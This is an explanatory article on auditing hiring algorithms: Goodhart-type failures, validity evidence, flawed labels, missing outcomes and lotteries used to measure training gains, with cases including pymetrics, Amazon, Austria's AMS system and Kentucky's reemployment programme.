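# Auditing models that predict job performance, and whether the same audits work for AI capability tests

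## How a job-performance score can come apart from job performance

A learned predictor of job performance is a statistical model that gives each job applicant a score, which an employer uses to decide whom to interview, hire or train. Software fits the scoring rule to data about past or present workers, whereas an expert usually wrote the rule for older employment tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms.

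Auditing a model that predicts job performance means checking whether its scores are good enough for the way employers use them. AI developers rely on test scores for a similar decision, whether to release a new model, so some of the same checks may work there too. The checks are easier to learn in hiring, where psychologists have been developing them since the early twentieth century.

### From an application to a decision

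To build a model that predicts job performance, a developer needs inputs, such as the words of a résumé, the answers in a recorded interview, the moves in an online game or the marks on a test. The developer also needs a training outcome, which is a recorded fact about workers such as a supervisor's rating or length of stay. A fitting procedure searches for the combination of inputs that best reproduces that outcome, and the result is the model. The model turns a new applicant's inputs into a score. A cut score, the value at which the decision changes, determines whether the applicant is invited or rejected. The U.S. Department of Labor's guide to testing for employers uses "test" for any procedure that samples behaviour or performance, so a model of this kind is a test.

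Bommasani and colleagues obtained four years of records from the vendor pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers through December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored applicants from 0 to 1, and higher scores meant gameplay more like the employees'. In the standard version, pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications fell short, and hiring managers were unlikely to look at those.

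The classifier in that procedure estimates how closely an applicant resembles people the employer already has, which requires no record of how well anyone works. The employer influences the score mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples. If it picks its best people, the score reflects resemblance to those management considers best. Other vendors train on more direct outcomes. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) examined the public claims of 18 vendors and found that most tailored their assessments to the client and generally let the client choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or retention time. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for good work.

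Our running example is an invented call centre that has 500 applicants for 50 jobs and hires the 50 highest scorers. The vendor trained the model on calls handled per hour by the centre's current agents, but the centre wants agents who solve callers' problems so that nobody has to ring twice. We assume that the score has a correlation of 0.30 with later performance in that sense, though a real employer would have to estimate the figure. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 none.) This is an ordinary correlation for an employment test, and it means that the score accounts for 9% of the variance in performance (0.30 squared). The score can misjudge how well an applicant would serve callers because it predicts calls per hour imperfectly, and because calls per hour is itself an imperfect measure of good service.

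### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

These gaps matter more once someone acts on the number. In a 1975 article on UK monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. In versions of a related argument going back to 1969, the American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the process it is meant to measure. One of his examples was school tests, which he considered good indicators under ordinary teaching but poor ones once teachers teach for the score.

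Both laws are adages that group together failures with different causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds. In the paper's set-up, a "regulator" has a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M, and accepts the cases where M reaches some threshold. At the call centre, the regulator is the employer, G is good service, M is the score (or, one step back, calls per hour), and the threshold is the cut score.

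### Four kinds of failure

Regressional failure occurs because selecting for high scores also selects for noise. In the simplest model, M equals G plus normally distributed noise. An applicant with a very high M probably has a high G and also had some luck, so G will on average be lower than M suggests. The call centre's top 50 will include people who slept well the night before or happened to take to the games. At a correlation of 0.30, applicants who score two standard deviations above the mean should perform, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations above it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relation between proxy and goal, but "collapse" seems too strong here because a higher cut score still brings in better people in their model.

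Regressional failure is also the easiest kind to correct, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents. The paper uses the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. The remedy is to use Bayes' rule to discount the proxy for its known error. This corrects the employer's expectations but does not change who gets the job, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the ranking the same.

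The strength of the effect depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy and finds only a very weak Goodhart's law when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but far from negligible, then M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. An enormous score then most likely comes from an enormous error on an ordinary applicant, while a merely good score still partly reflects merit. At the call centre, this would require something like a software fault that occasionally records an impossibly fast reaction.

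Extremal failure occurs when selection favors scores in a range where nobody has observed how the score relates to performance. Suppose the agents in the training data handled between 6 and 12 calls an hour, and the faster agents also gave better service because they knew the products. The highest scores now go to applicants with a predicted rate of 18. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can fail. The true relation may be a curve that a straight line matched well enough between 6 and 12. Or the work itself may change above some speed, because agents can get through 18 calls an hour only by transferring the difficult ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. A Bayesian discount based on the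 old correlation doesn't help, because that correlation no longer holds.

Causal failure results from the employer's own intervention, and it can happen even when the employer understood the original relation perfectly. Suppose a manager sees that agents who handle more calls per hour give better service, and sets the phone system to end every call after five minutes. Product knowledge used to produce both short calls and satisfied callers, but now calls per hour rises because of the timer. Any model the vendor trains on the new records will be fitting a number that contains little information about service. A benign intervention can have the same statistical effect. If the centre teaches every agent the products to the same high standard, service may well improve, but calls per hour will no longer distinguish good agents from weak ones, because the product knowledge that tied speed to service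 no longer varies.

In adversarial failure, the pressure comes from other people with their own goals. For example, somebody posts online that one of the games rewards rapid clicking, and applicants practise it. Nobody had practised when the vendor collected its data, so practice played no part in the relation the vendor measured between game scores and work. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the applicants have found and changed a cause of the score that was constant when the regulator studied it. Manheim and Garrabrant name the incentive-driven version after the cobra effect, a term from a perhaps apocryphal story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. They also place Campbell's law in the adversarial class.

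The classification defines four kinds of failure and includes small models of them. It does not show how often each happens in hiring, and the four often occur together. It is useful to an auditor because the remedies differ. For example, a larger sample improves the estimate of the regressional discount but does nothing about applicants who have practised.

### Reliability and validity evidence

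Employment psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistent a person's score is when they are retested under conditions that differ only in ways that should not matter. The call centre could ask 100 applicants to play the games again after two weeks and correlate the two sets of scores. A low correlation would mean that much of the score is luck, which is one source of regressional failure. A high correlation would leave most other kinds of failure possible, since a game can consistently measure clicking speed, and a well-coached applicant may do equally well both times.

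Consistent software does not make a learned model's scores reliable, though the two are easy to confuse. The pymetrics models return the same score for the same gameplay every time, and Bommasani and colleagues used this to compute how applicants would have fared at positions they never applied for. But this consistency doesn't show whether a person would play the same way next week. Because pymetrics reused stored gameplay for 330 days, one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances for most of a year.

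Validity is how well evidence supports a particular use of a score. US federal guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008), allow three types of study: criterion-related, content and construct. Psychologists now tend to treat these as different evidence for a single claim. Federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978 and are now withdrawing them. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the version that applies to private employers stays in effect until a final rule replaces it, and the professional standards are unaffected. The main professional standards are the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP).

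A criterion-related study compares scores with a criterion, the measured outcome that the score is meant to predict. The call centre might score its applicants, wait a year and correlate the scores with supervisors' ratings. This measures the regressional discount directly, although the people in the study have usually already been selected, and their narrower range of scores tends to make a predictor look weaker than it is. The study can detect extremal failure only if it includes people who score as high as future recruits will, and causal or adversarial failure only if the centre repeats it after the phone timer arrives or the advice on clicking spreads. It also doesn't test the criterion itself, so if the criterion is calls per hour, the result could look excellent while callers ring back angry.

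Content evidence requires no outcome data. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, it supports a selection procedure to the extent that the procedure is a representative sample of the job's content. Three mock calls with difficult customers could plausibly be such a sample, unlike a clicking game. Comparing the test with a list of agents' daily tasks can expose a badly chosen proxy before anyone is hired, but it can't estimate noise or show that the relation between scores and job performance changes at high scores. Content evidence may offer some protection against adversarial failure, because applicants who practise realistic calls are practising the job, but if the three scripts leaked, applicants could rehearse those instead.

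Construct evidence concerns the quality that a test is meant to measure, such as patience. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) calls for the employer to show empirically that the procedure is validly related to the construct and that the construct is validly related to important work behaviour, with at least one criterion-related study supporting the link to work. The *Uniform Guidelines* describe the effort as extensive and arduous, which may be why an employer would prefer to avoid it. But construct evidence bears most directly on why a score predicts anything, so it gives the best chance of foreseeing causal and adversarial failure. If researchers find that the game score correlates more strongly with video game experience than with patience, the centre knows in advance that practice will raise it. The centre still needs new data to find out whether applicants have started to practise.

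### Accuracy, meaning and group outcomes

People use the word "audit" for at least three exercises. In an audit of accuracy, the auditor checks how stable the scores are and how well they predict the criterion. In an audit of meaning, the auditor examines whether the criterion and the signals the model uses to compute its score reflect good work at all. In an audit of group outcomes, the auditor compares how applicants of different races, sexes or ages fare under the score.

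A tool can pass one check and fail another. If the call centre chose its 50 recruits by lottery, it would select every group at the same rate over many rounds, but the lottery would not predict performance. The centre's model might predict calls per hour well and treat all groups alike, yet still favour people who rush callers off the line.

The pymetrics records show that the result of an audit can depend heavily on how the auditor runs it. Across all positions together, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. That is a ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths mark below which US practice flags a group's selection rate. The vendor's own researchers had earlier reported a similar passing result. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of all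 applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions. Pooling had averaged them with the rest. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the gameplay features predict performance, so neither result shows whether the applicants the models turned away would have done the work any worse than those they recommended.

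## Auditing the outcome the model was trained to predict

Whether the rejected applicants would have done worse depends on what counts as good work. A learned model's definition of good work is the outcome it was trained to predict, which machine-learning engineers call the label. If the label measures good work poorly, a more accurate model only reproduces the label's errors more faithfully. Auditors should therefore examine the label before they calculate how well the score predicts it.

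*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, puts job analysis first. Someone must define the work, the knowledge and skills it requires, and the criterion the score should predict. An auditor who arrives after the vendor has chosen a label can do the same analysis and compare the label with it.

### What the label leaves out and what else moves it

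Psychologists distinguish two ways a criterion can differ from good performance, using terms that go back to a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. Criterion deficiency is the part of good performance that the criterion misses. Criterion contamination is anything that affects the criterion but isn't part of good performance.

To look for deficiency, the auditor lists what good performance consists of and asks whether the label would rise if a worker did better at each item. The auditor should write the list before looking at the employer's data, because a list made from the data will contain only what the employer already records. To look for contamination, the auditor asks what else could raise or lower the label. For our call centre, where the label is calls handled per hour, the result might look like this.

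| What differs between agents | Part of good service? | Effect on calls per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the products | Yes | Raises it |
| Staying on the line until the problem is solved | Yes | Lowers it |
| Leaving clear notes for the next agent | Yes | Lowers it slightly |
| Working a shift with simple calls | No | Raises it |
| Transferring difficult calls | No | Raises it |

Of these factors, only product knowledge improves the label by making the agent better at the job. Patience and note-taking are serious cases of deficiency, because they are part of good performance but make the agent's label worse. Easy shifts and transferred calls are contamination, because they improve the label for reasons other than good performance.

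Suppose that good service, G, is the sum of product knowledge and patience, and that calls per hour, L, is the sum of product knowledge and the ease of the shift. (This is more favorable to the label than the table is, because patience no longer affects calls per hour.) Assume also that product knowledge, patience and ease of shift are independent, each with a variance of 1. G and L share only product knowledge, so their covariance is 1. Each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.5. Even if a model predicted calls per hour perfectly, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.5 with good service.

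A vendor who compares models by their accuracy on the label can keep the wrong one. A model that detected only easy shifts would have a correlation of 0.71 with the label and 0 with good service. A model that detected only patience would have the reverse, so the vendor would reject it even though it was the one that predicted good service.

A model can predict from a job application who will work easy shifts if, for example, applicants state on the form whether they can work nights, and night callers mostly want to reset a password. Auditors should look first for contamination like this, which can be predicted from the application, because it becomes part of the score. Other contamination, such as a slow computer at one desk, acts as noise and makes the label harder to fit. Unreliable supervisor ratings do similar harm.

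Contamination and deficiency also need different remedies. The centre can reduce contamination by comparing agents only with others on the same shift and queue, or by moving agents between shifts to see whether their numbers stay the same. Adjusting the existing numbers won't fix deficiency, because the missing information isn't in them. The centre has to measure something new, such as the share of callers who ring again within a week. That measure is contaminated too, since agents who receive the hardest problems will have more repeat callers. Combining several measures helps, but somebody has to choose the weights. Brogden and Taylor had a separate term for choosing them badly, criterion distortion.

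A field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, which Zhao and Wei summarise, shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. It randomly assigned applicants, mostly for entry-level service jobs, to an AI interviewer or a human one, while human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. The AI interviews raised the rate of job offers by 12%, and the rates at which applicants started work and stayed at least a month by 18%. Performance records existed for only some of the people hired, and in those the researchers found no significant difference in productivity. An employer would therefore have seen a clear improvement in offers or early retention, but no significant difference if it had measured only productivity. Employers do benefit when people stay longer, but a label that records early retention does not measure output.

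### Learning to recognise current employees

A label can leave out performance entirely. Bommasani and colleagues describe how pymetrics labeled current employees as positive examples and random profiles as negative ones. Any difference between the two groups would help the classifier, even if it was unrelated to job performance.

Suppose 60% of the employees play one of the games cautiously, compared with 30% of the random profiles. If both groups carry equal weight in training, a classifier that used only this habit would give a cautious player a score of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67. It would give everyone else 0.40/(0.40 + 0.70), or 0.36. With a cut score of 0.5, cautious players pass and the others fail. Now suppose caution is as common among the employer's worst employees as among its best. The classifier would then be recommending people based on a habit that doesn't help predict who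 performs well in the job.

Employees can differ from random profiles for many reasons unrelated to ability. The employer may have advertised in certain places, earlier managers may have liked a certain type, and some kinds of people may have found the job bearable enough to stay. Some of the people behind the random profiles would also do the job well, but training uses them as negative examples and so treats them as unsuitable. The ranking would still be correct if the chosen employees were a random sample of everyone who could do the job well, but in practice they are the ones who applied, got hired and stayed.

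*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, gives a more favourable account of the same vendor. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. It says that a job analyst asked the client how it measured performance in the role, and the client supplied performance data and its employees' gameplay. The positive examples were typically 50 to 100 high-performing employees. The vendor drew a comparison group from its database to resemble the likely applicants. An earlier report on the same audit, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, adds that the performance measures varied from client to client and that pymetrics staff distilled them into the data used as labels. An auditor of the label would want to see how staff did this for each position, which measure the client used, and why the client chose it.

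The two accounts may describe different clients or different years. Choosing high performers is better than choosing any 50 employees, but it does not remove the problem in the example. The classifier still contrasts high performers with outsiders, so a habit that the employer's good and bad employees share will still raise an applicant's score. To learn what separates good from bad work, the vendor would have to contrast strong and weak performers in the same job. Employers may be reluctant to label people as weak, and the groups would be small. The model would also learn only from people the employer had already selected.

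Wilson and his fellow auditors agreed with pymetrics to examine whether its models complied with the four-fifths rule on group selection rates. They left out whether the games measured human capabilities and whether those capabilities related to job performance, questions they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

One of their tests is still informative about labels. They supplied manipulated employee data to see whether a biased model could get through the vendor's checks. In one scenario they considered, a client has a single employee play the games 50 times and invents performance records for 50 people. In every attempt, the software either failed to produce a compliant model or removed the group disparity from the one it built. Both results count as a pass in an audit of group outcomes, but the second is worrying for an audit of the label, because a model can learn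 from distorted examples of good employees and still satisfy the four-fifths rule.

### Labels from past hiring decisions

Other models learn from what recruiters decided about earlier applicants. This gives the developer far more data than performance records do, since every past application has an outcome. But the label is then a recruiter's opinion, formed before the applicant had done any work. According to the US think tank Brookings, such screening tools are built to reproduce past decisions and can carry over the human biases that employers bought them to avoid.

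In the best-known case, Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for rating résumés. A team had begun work on it in 2014, using résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The tool's models learned to give lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made the models neutral towards those terms but could not rule out that other terms had the same effect. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

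Amazon did not publish the exact label, so it's hard to say how much of the result came from recruiters' past choices and how much from the make-up of the applicant pool. Either way, the engineers tried to fix the model by changing its inputs. If the label rewards resemblance to the men a company used to hire, it will still do so after one word is removed, and fitting will put more weight on anything else in a résumé that correlates with being a man. If the engineers had replaced the label with a sound measure of how well people later did the job, the word "women's" would have lost most of its predictive value.

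### Why "not hired" is a missing outcome

Labels from hiring decisions have another defect, which would remain even if recruiters had no biases. Before anyone can decide to hire an applicant, somebody has to see the application and act on it. Zhao and Wei write the chance of a recorded success as a product of probabilities. In the case of hiring:

P(hired) = P(seen) × P(invited, if seen) × P(chosen, if invited)

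The formula assumes that everyone who is chosen was invited, and that everyone who is invited was seen. A model trained on "hired" against "not hired" learns to predict the whole product. But an employer looking for good workers cares mainly about the last factor, the chance that an invited person is chosen, and only if the people choosing are good judges.

Suppose recruiters see one applicant's application with a probability of 0.8, because it arrives early and appears at the top of the screen. If they see it, they invite her to an interview with a probability of 0.5, and if they interview her, they choose her with a probability of 0.5, so her chance of being hired is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. A second applicant applies late, and recruiters see his application with a probability of 0.2. If they see it, they also invite him with a probability of 0.5, but they choose him after an interview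 with a probability of 0.8, so his chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%. A model that predicted hiring perfectly would score the first applicant two and a half times as high, even though interviewers are more likely to choose the second if they meet him. If application time is among the inputs, the model will give higher scores to people who apply early.

The negative label, "not hired", groups together people about whom the employer knows very different things. Imagine that in an earlier round, before it had a model, the call centre received 500 applications for 50 jobs. Recruiters opened 200 applications, invited 100 people to interview and hired 50. Of the 450 applicants who were not hired, 300 had applications that nobody opened, 100 had theirs opened but were not invited, and 50 failed the interview. If the vendor enters all 450 as negative examples, two-thirds of them show only that recruiters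 did not open the application.

The 450 applicants who were not hired have no performance outcomes, not even those whom interviewers turned down. Zhao and Wei conclude that such outcomes should count as missing. Suppose 40 of the 50 people hired turned out well. If the vendor treats everyone else as a failure, 8% of applicants would have been good at the job (40 of 500). If every rejected applicant would have done well, the figure would be 98% (490 of 500). The centre's records are compatible with any figure in that range. By coding "not hired" as zero, the vendor chooses the lowest one without evidence.

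The same mistake can occur with people the employer did hire. If the label is whether an agent stays for a year, nobody yet knows the outcome for an agent who joined three months ago. Zhao and Wei recommend that evaluators state how long they followed people, when each outcome became available and how they handled outcomes not yet known. An auditor can ask for those dates and check whether the vendor counted recent recruits as having left, or dropped them without saying so.

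A model trained on past hiring decisions can still be useful for predicting hiring decisions. A job board, for example, might reasonably want to know which openings are likely to get a user an interview. But it is a mistake to use that prediction as an estimate of how well the user would do the work.

### When a label changes its meaning

A label that passed the audit some years ago may no longer pass it because the job has changed. In software development, for example, AI tools have recently sped up some parts of the job much more than others.

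*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would already be using AI. One measure was commits, which are recorded bundles of changes to the code. Commits rose by about 40% with tools that complete code as the developer types. The cumulative increase was about 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

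The increases were much smaller further along the production process. Lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level, while the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50% and the number of releases, or packaged versions of the software, by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and launching products. Eastwood notes in a summary, *AI boosts worker productivity*, that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% with the 140% than with the 180%, but the gap is still wide.

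Suppose a vendor trains a model to predict commits per year. Before AI tools existed, two developers each made 1,000 commits and 10 releases in a year. One of them then adopts all the tools and gets the average benefit, which brings her to 2,800 commits and 13 releases. She is now 2.8 times as productive as her colleague when measured by commits, but 1.3 times as productive when measured by releases. If the vendor pools old and new records, the model will partly learn to recognise people who work with AI tools, so tool use has become a contaminant. Tool use may also change how developers rank, because Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among the less active ones.

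Their study is limited as evidence about hiring because it did not test whether commits predicted anyone's job performance. It is also observational and relies mainly on public code. Releases are an imperfect measure of useful work too. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. The study does show that the ratio between an easily counted activity and a later result can more than double within a few years. An auditor should ask for the date of every label and the tools the worker had at the time, and check on recent records whether the label still rises and falls with something closer to the goal. The call centre would face the same problem if it gave some of its agents software that drafts their replies.

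### Training places and the gain from training

Employers and public agencies also use scores to decide who gets a place on a training course, which changes what the label ought to be. An employer filling a job wants people who will perform well. An agency that wants as many people as possible to find work should give its limited training places to the people whose chances the training will improve most.

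Suppose job seeker A has a 70% chance of finding a job without training and a 72% chance with it, while job seeker B has a 30% chance without training and a 45% chance with it. A model that predicts employment ranks A first, whether it learned from people who had the training or from people who hadn't. But if the agency trains 100 people like A, it can expect only 2 more of them to find work, compared with 15 more if it trains 100 people like B.

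The mistake would not show up in the usual reports. An agency that trained 100 people like A could report that 72% of its graduates had found work, compared with 45% for an agency that trained 100 people like B. The first agency would look better and its model would look accurate, even though almost all of its graduates who found work would have found it without the training.

Reversing the ranking doesn't work either, because a low predicted chance of employment does not imply a large gain from training. A third job seeker, C, might have a 5% chance without training and 6% with it, perhaps because an illness keeps him from working. A rule that favoured the lowest predicted chances would put C ahead of B. An agency may decide to help C first because his need is greatest, but that decision would rest on values rather than on evidence that the course would help him.

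The gain is also harder to obtain as a label, because each person either takes the course or doesn't, so no individual's record shows both outcomes. An agency can estimate only average gains, by comparing groups of similar people with and without training. If caseworkers chose who was trained, the two groups may differ in motivation or health, and the comparison will mix those differences with the effect of the course. Assigning places by lottery avoids this because any such differences between the groups are then due to chance.

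### Austria's job-seeker algorithm

Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, developed a model to help allocate support of this kind. According to the country's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the model calculated the probability that a job seeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain future period. Its inputs included age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career and the regional labour market. They did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing. The result placed people in groups with high, medium or low prospects, and advisers were to start their assessment from that result.

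The AMS intended to give the middle group the most support, according to a news agency report in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. This is more sensible than favouring people with the highest scores. If A fell in the high group and B in the middle one, the rule would rightly favour B. But the rule assumes that support helps people with medium prospects most, and a prediction of days in work cannot test that assumption. Two people in the middle group with the same score might benefit from a course to very different degrees.

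The legal dispute concerned data protection. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide introduction in January 2021. It objected that the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for processing the data and that the system made automated decisions of a kind the law prohibits. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that judgment aside in December 2023. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). It found that the system did not break the EU's data protection law because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the result. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority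 could still attempt an extraordinary one.

A court has found the tool lawful, and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, takes the ruling to support the tool's continued use. However, the AMS had to delete the system and its data in the autumn of 2020, and VOL.AT reports that AMS head Johannes Kopf said the service will not revive it. The litigation did not settle whether the three groups were a good guide to who would benefit from support.

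### Kentucky's lotteries and the audit that follows

An American programme from the 1990s shows how an agency can find out. Federal law required states to identify new claimants of unemployment benefit who were likely to use up their entitlement, and to refer them to employment services. Kentucky's model predicted how much of the entitlement each claimant would use and turned this into a score from 1 to 20. Each week, local offices referred claimants from the highest score down until the places ran out. Often more claimants shared the last score than there were places left, so a lottery decided which of them would be referred.

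Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, used these lotteries as an experiment with almost 2,000 claimants. Claimants selected for the programme drew benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks and earned over $1,000 more in the following year than those who lost the lottery. Much of the effect came early, as people stopped claiming soon after a letter told them they would have to attend. Some of them seem to have responded to the obligation rather than to any help, which complicates the meaning of "gain".

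The number of places and claimants differed between offices and weeks, so ties occurred at many scores. The researchers could therefore test whether the programme helped claimants with higher scores more, as the state's ranking implied. They found no clear evidence that it did. Kentucky's score may have predicted long spells of unemployment well enough, but it was not a good guide to who would benefit most.

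Any agency that has more applicants than places can do the same audit. Near the cut score, it replaces the strict ranking with a lottery, follows winners and losers for the same length of time, and subtracts the losers' average outcome from the winners'. This raises little ethical concern, because somebody has to go without a place anyway and the score barely distinguishes the people involved. But a lottery at a single cut score measures the gain only for people near that score. To learn whether the ranking is right, the agency needs lotteries at several scores. It can get them if its cut score varies, as in Kentucky, or if it sets aside some places for lotteries among low, middle and high scorers.

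Comparing the gains from training across scores requires many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 30% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, an agency needs about 350 people with training and 350 without. To detect a 10-percentage-point difference between the gains of two score groups, it needs about four times as many people in total. A small programme would have to pool data from several years or offices.

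An employer can also use a lottery near the cut score to obtain some of its missing outcomes. The call centre could hire its top 40 applicants as usual and fill the last 10 jobs by lottery from the next 20. Some of the winners would have been rejected under the ranking alone, and their later work would show whether the ranking was accurate for them. Ten people are too few for a conclusion, so the centre would have to repeat this over many rounds, and it would still have no outcomes for applicants far below the cut.

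The agency can use the gains at different scores to decide how to allocate training places with its model. If gains rise with the score, ranking by the score is reasonable. If they fall, as they do between B and A, the agency should reverse the ranking over the range it has tested. If they are flat, the score doesn't help identify who benefits most, and the agency might as well choose by need or by lottery.

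## Checking whether scores predict later performance

After finding an outcome that reflects good work, an auditor must check whether the scores predict it. A full criterion-related study takes a year or more, so employers and vendors often run a shorter version, and researchers then adjust the result with formulas. These adjustments can introduce large errors. After re-examining them, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that selection procedures remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

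### A validity study from start to finish

To test the vendor's score before using it to hire anyone, the call centre starts with the job analysis described earlier. It is hard to match a learned model's inputs to the skills the job requires, because the model may use thousands of inputs that nobody designed to measure anything in particular. *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins* presented SIOP's views on AI-based assessments to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law. Tippins argues that a correlation alone is not enough to show that a score is relevant to the job.

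The centre then chooses its criterion and writes down how to measure it. The centre shouldn't reuse the vendor's label, calls per hour, because it leaves out much of what makes service good. Supervisors could instead rate a random sample of each agent's recorded calls.

Next, all 500 applicants play the games, but the vendor keeps the scores sealed and the centre hires 50 people in its usual way. Supervisors must not see the scores either. If they know that a new agent scored 0.9, they may rate her more generously, and that alone could produce a correlation between scores and ratings. The vendor also has to freeze the model. Tippins points out that many platforms can update their algorithms whenever new data arrive, so two applicants may get scores from different versions, and each version needs its own evidence.

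After a year, the centre collects the ratings. It should have decided beforehand how to treat agents who left. If it drops those who resigned in the first months, it may discard many of the failures it wanted the score to predict.

The centre can now correlate scores with ratings, but 50 people give only a rough estimate. If the correlation is 0.30, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, so the score might be nearly useless or better than almost any known test. With 400 people, the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.39. Small samples have long been common in this field. Sackett and colleagues report that the US Employment Service's studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) averaged 75 people each in the earlier set and 146 in the later one.

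For a learned model, an auditor should also require that the correlation come from people whose records weren't used to build the model or choose between versions of it, because fitting picks up chance patterns. Suppose a developer records 20 measures of gameplay for 101 agents, all unrelated to performance, and fits a linear regression, which adds up the measures using the weights that best match the agents' ratings. On average, the fitted scores will account for 20/100 of the variance in those ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. Among new agents, the expected correlation is zero. The best people to test the model on are those who applied later, since the employer will use it on later applicants.

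### Testing current employees instead

The centre could get an answer within weeks by having its current agents play the games and comparing their scores with their latest ratings. Psychologists call this a concurrent design and the slower one a predictive design. Sackett and colleagues list seven research collections in which between 74% and 98% of the studies were concurrent.

Current agents differ from applicants in ways that can push the correlation up or down. Their jobs don't depend on the games, so some won't try hard. If experienced agents do well in a game because it resembles the centre's own software, the score will seem to predict performance, although no applicant could have had that advantage. Some of the weakest agents have also already left. Tippins adds that a model built on employees who don't resemble the applicants may apply to only part of the applicant pool.

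Both designs share a further problem, which is that they include only people the employer hired.

### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

If an employer hires people with high scores, the scores among its staff will lie close together, and a narrow range of scores can explain little of the difference in performance. Psychologists call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation among the hires, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among hires. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) If the employer selected on the score directly, the correlation among all applicants is

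R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

The formula comes from splitting the variance in performance into two parts. Among the hires, the score explains a share r² and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. The standard deviation of scores is u times as large among applicants, so the explained part grows to u²r², while the unexplained part stays the same. The explained share among applicants is therefore u²r² / (u²r² + 1 − r²), and R is its square root.

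Suppose the correlation among hires is 0.185 and their scores are 0.6 times as spread out as the applicants'. Then u is 1/0.6, or 1.67, and R is 0.30. An employer that hires the top half of its applicants by score gets a ratio of 0.6. The call centre plans to hire only the top tenth, which reduces the ratio to about 0.41. If it did its validity study on those 50 people, a score with a true correlation of 0.30 would show a correlation of only about 0.13.

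The formula assumes that the relation between score and performance is a straight line, with the same scatter around it at every score. An extremal failure, in which the relation changes at high scores, would break that assumption. The formula also needs the right value of u, which Sackett and colleagues believe their field got wrong, including in their own earlier research and teaching.

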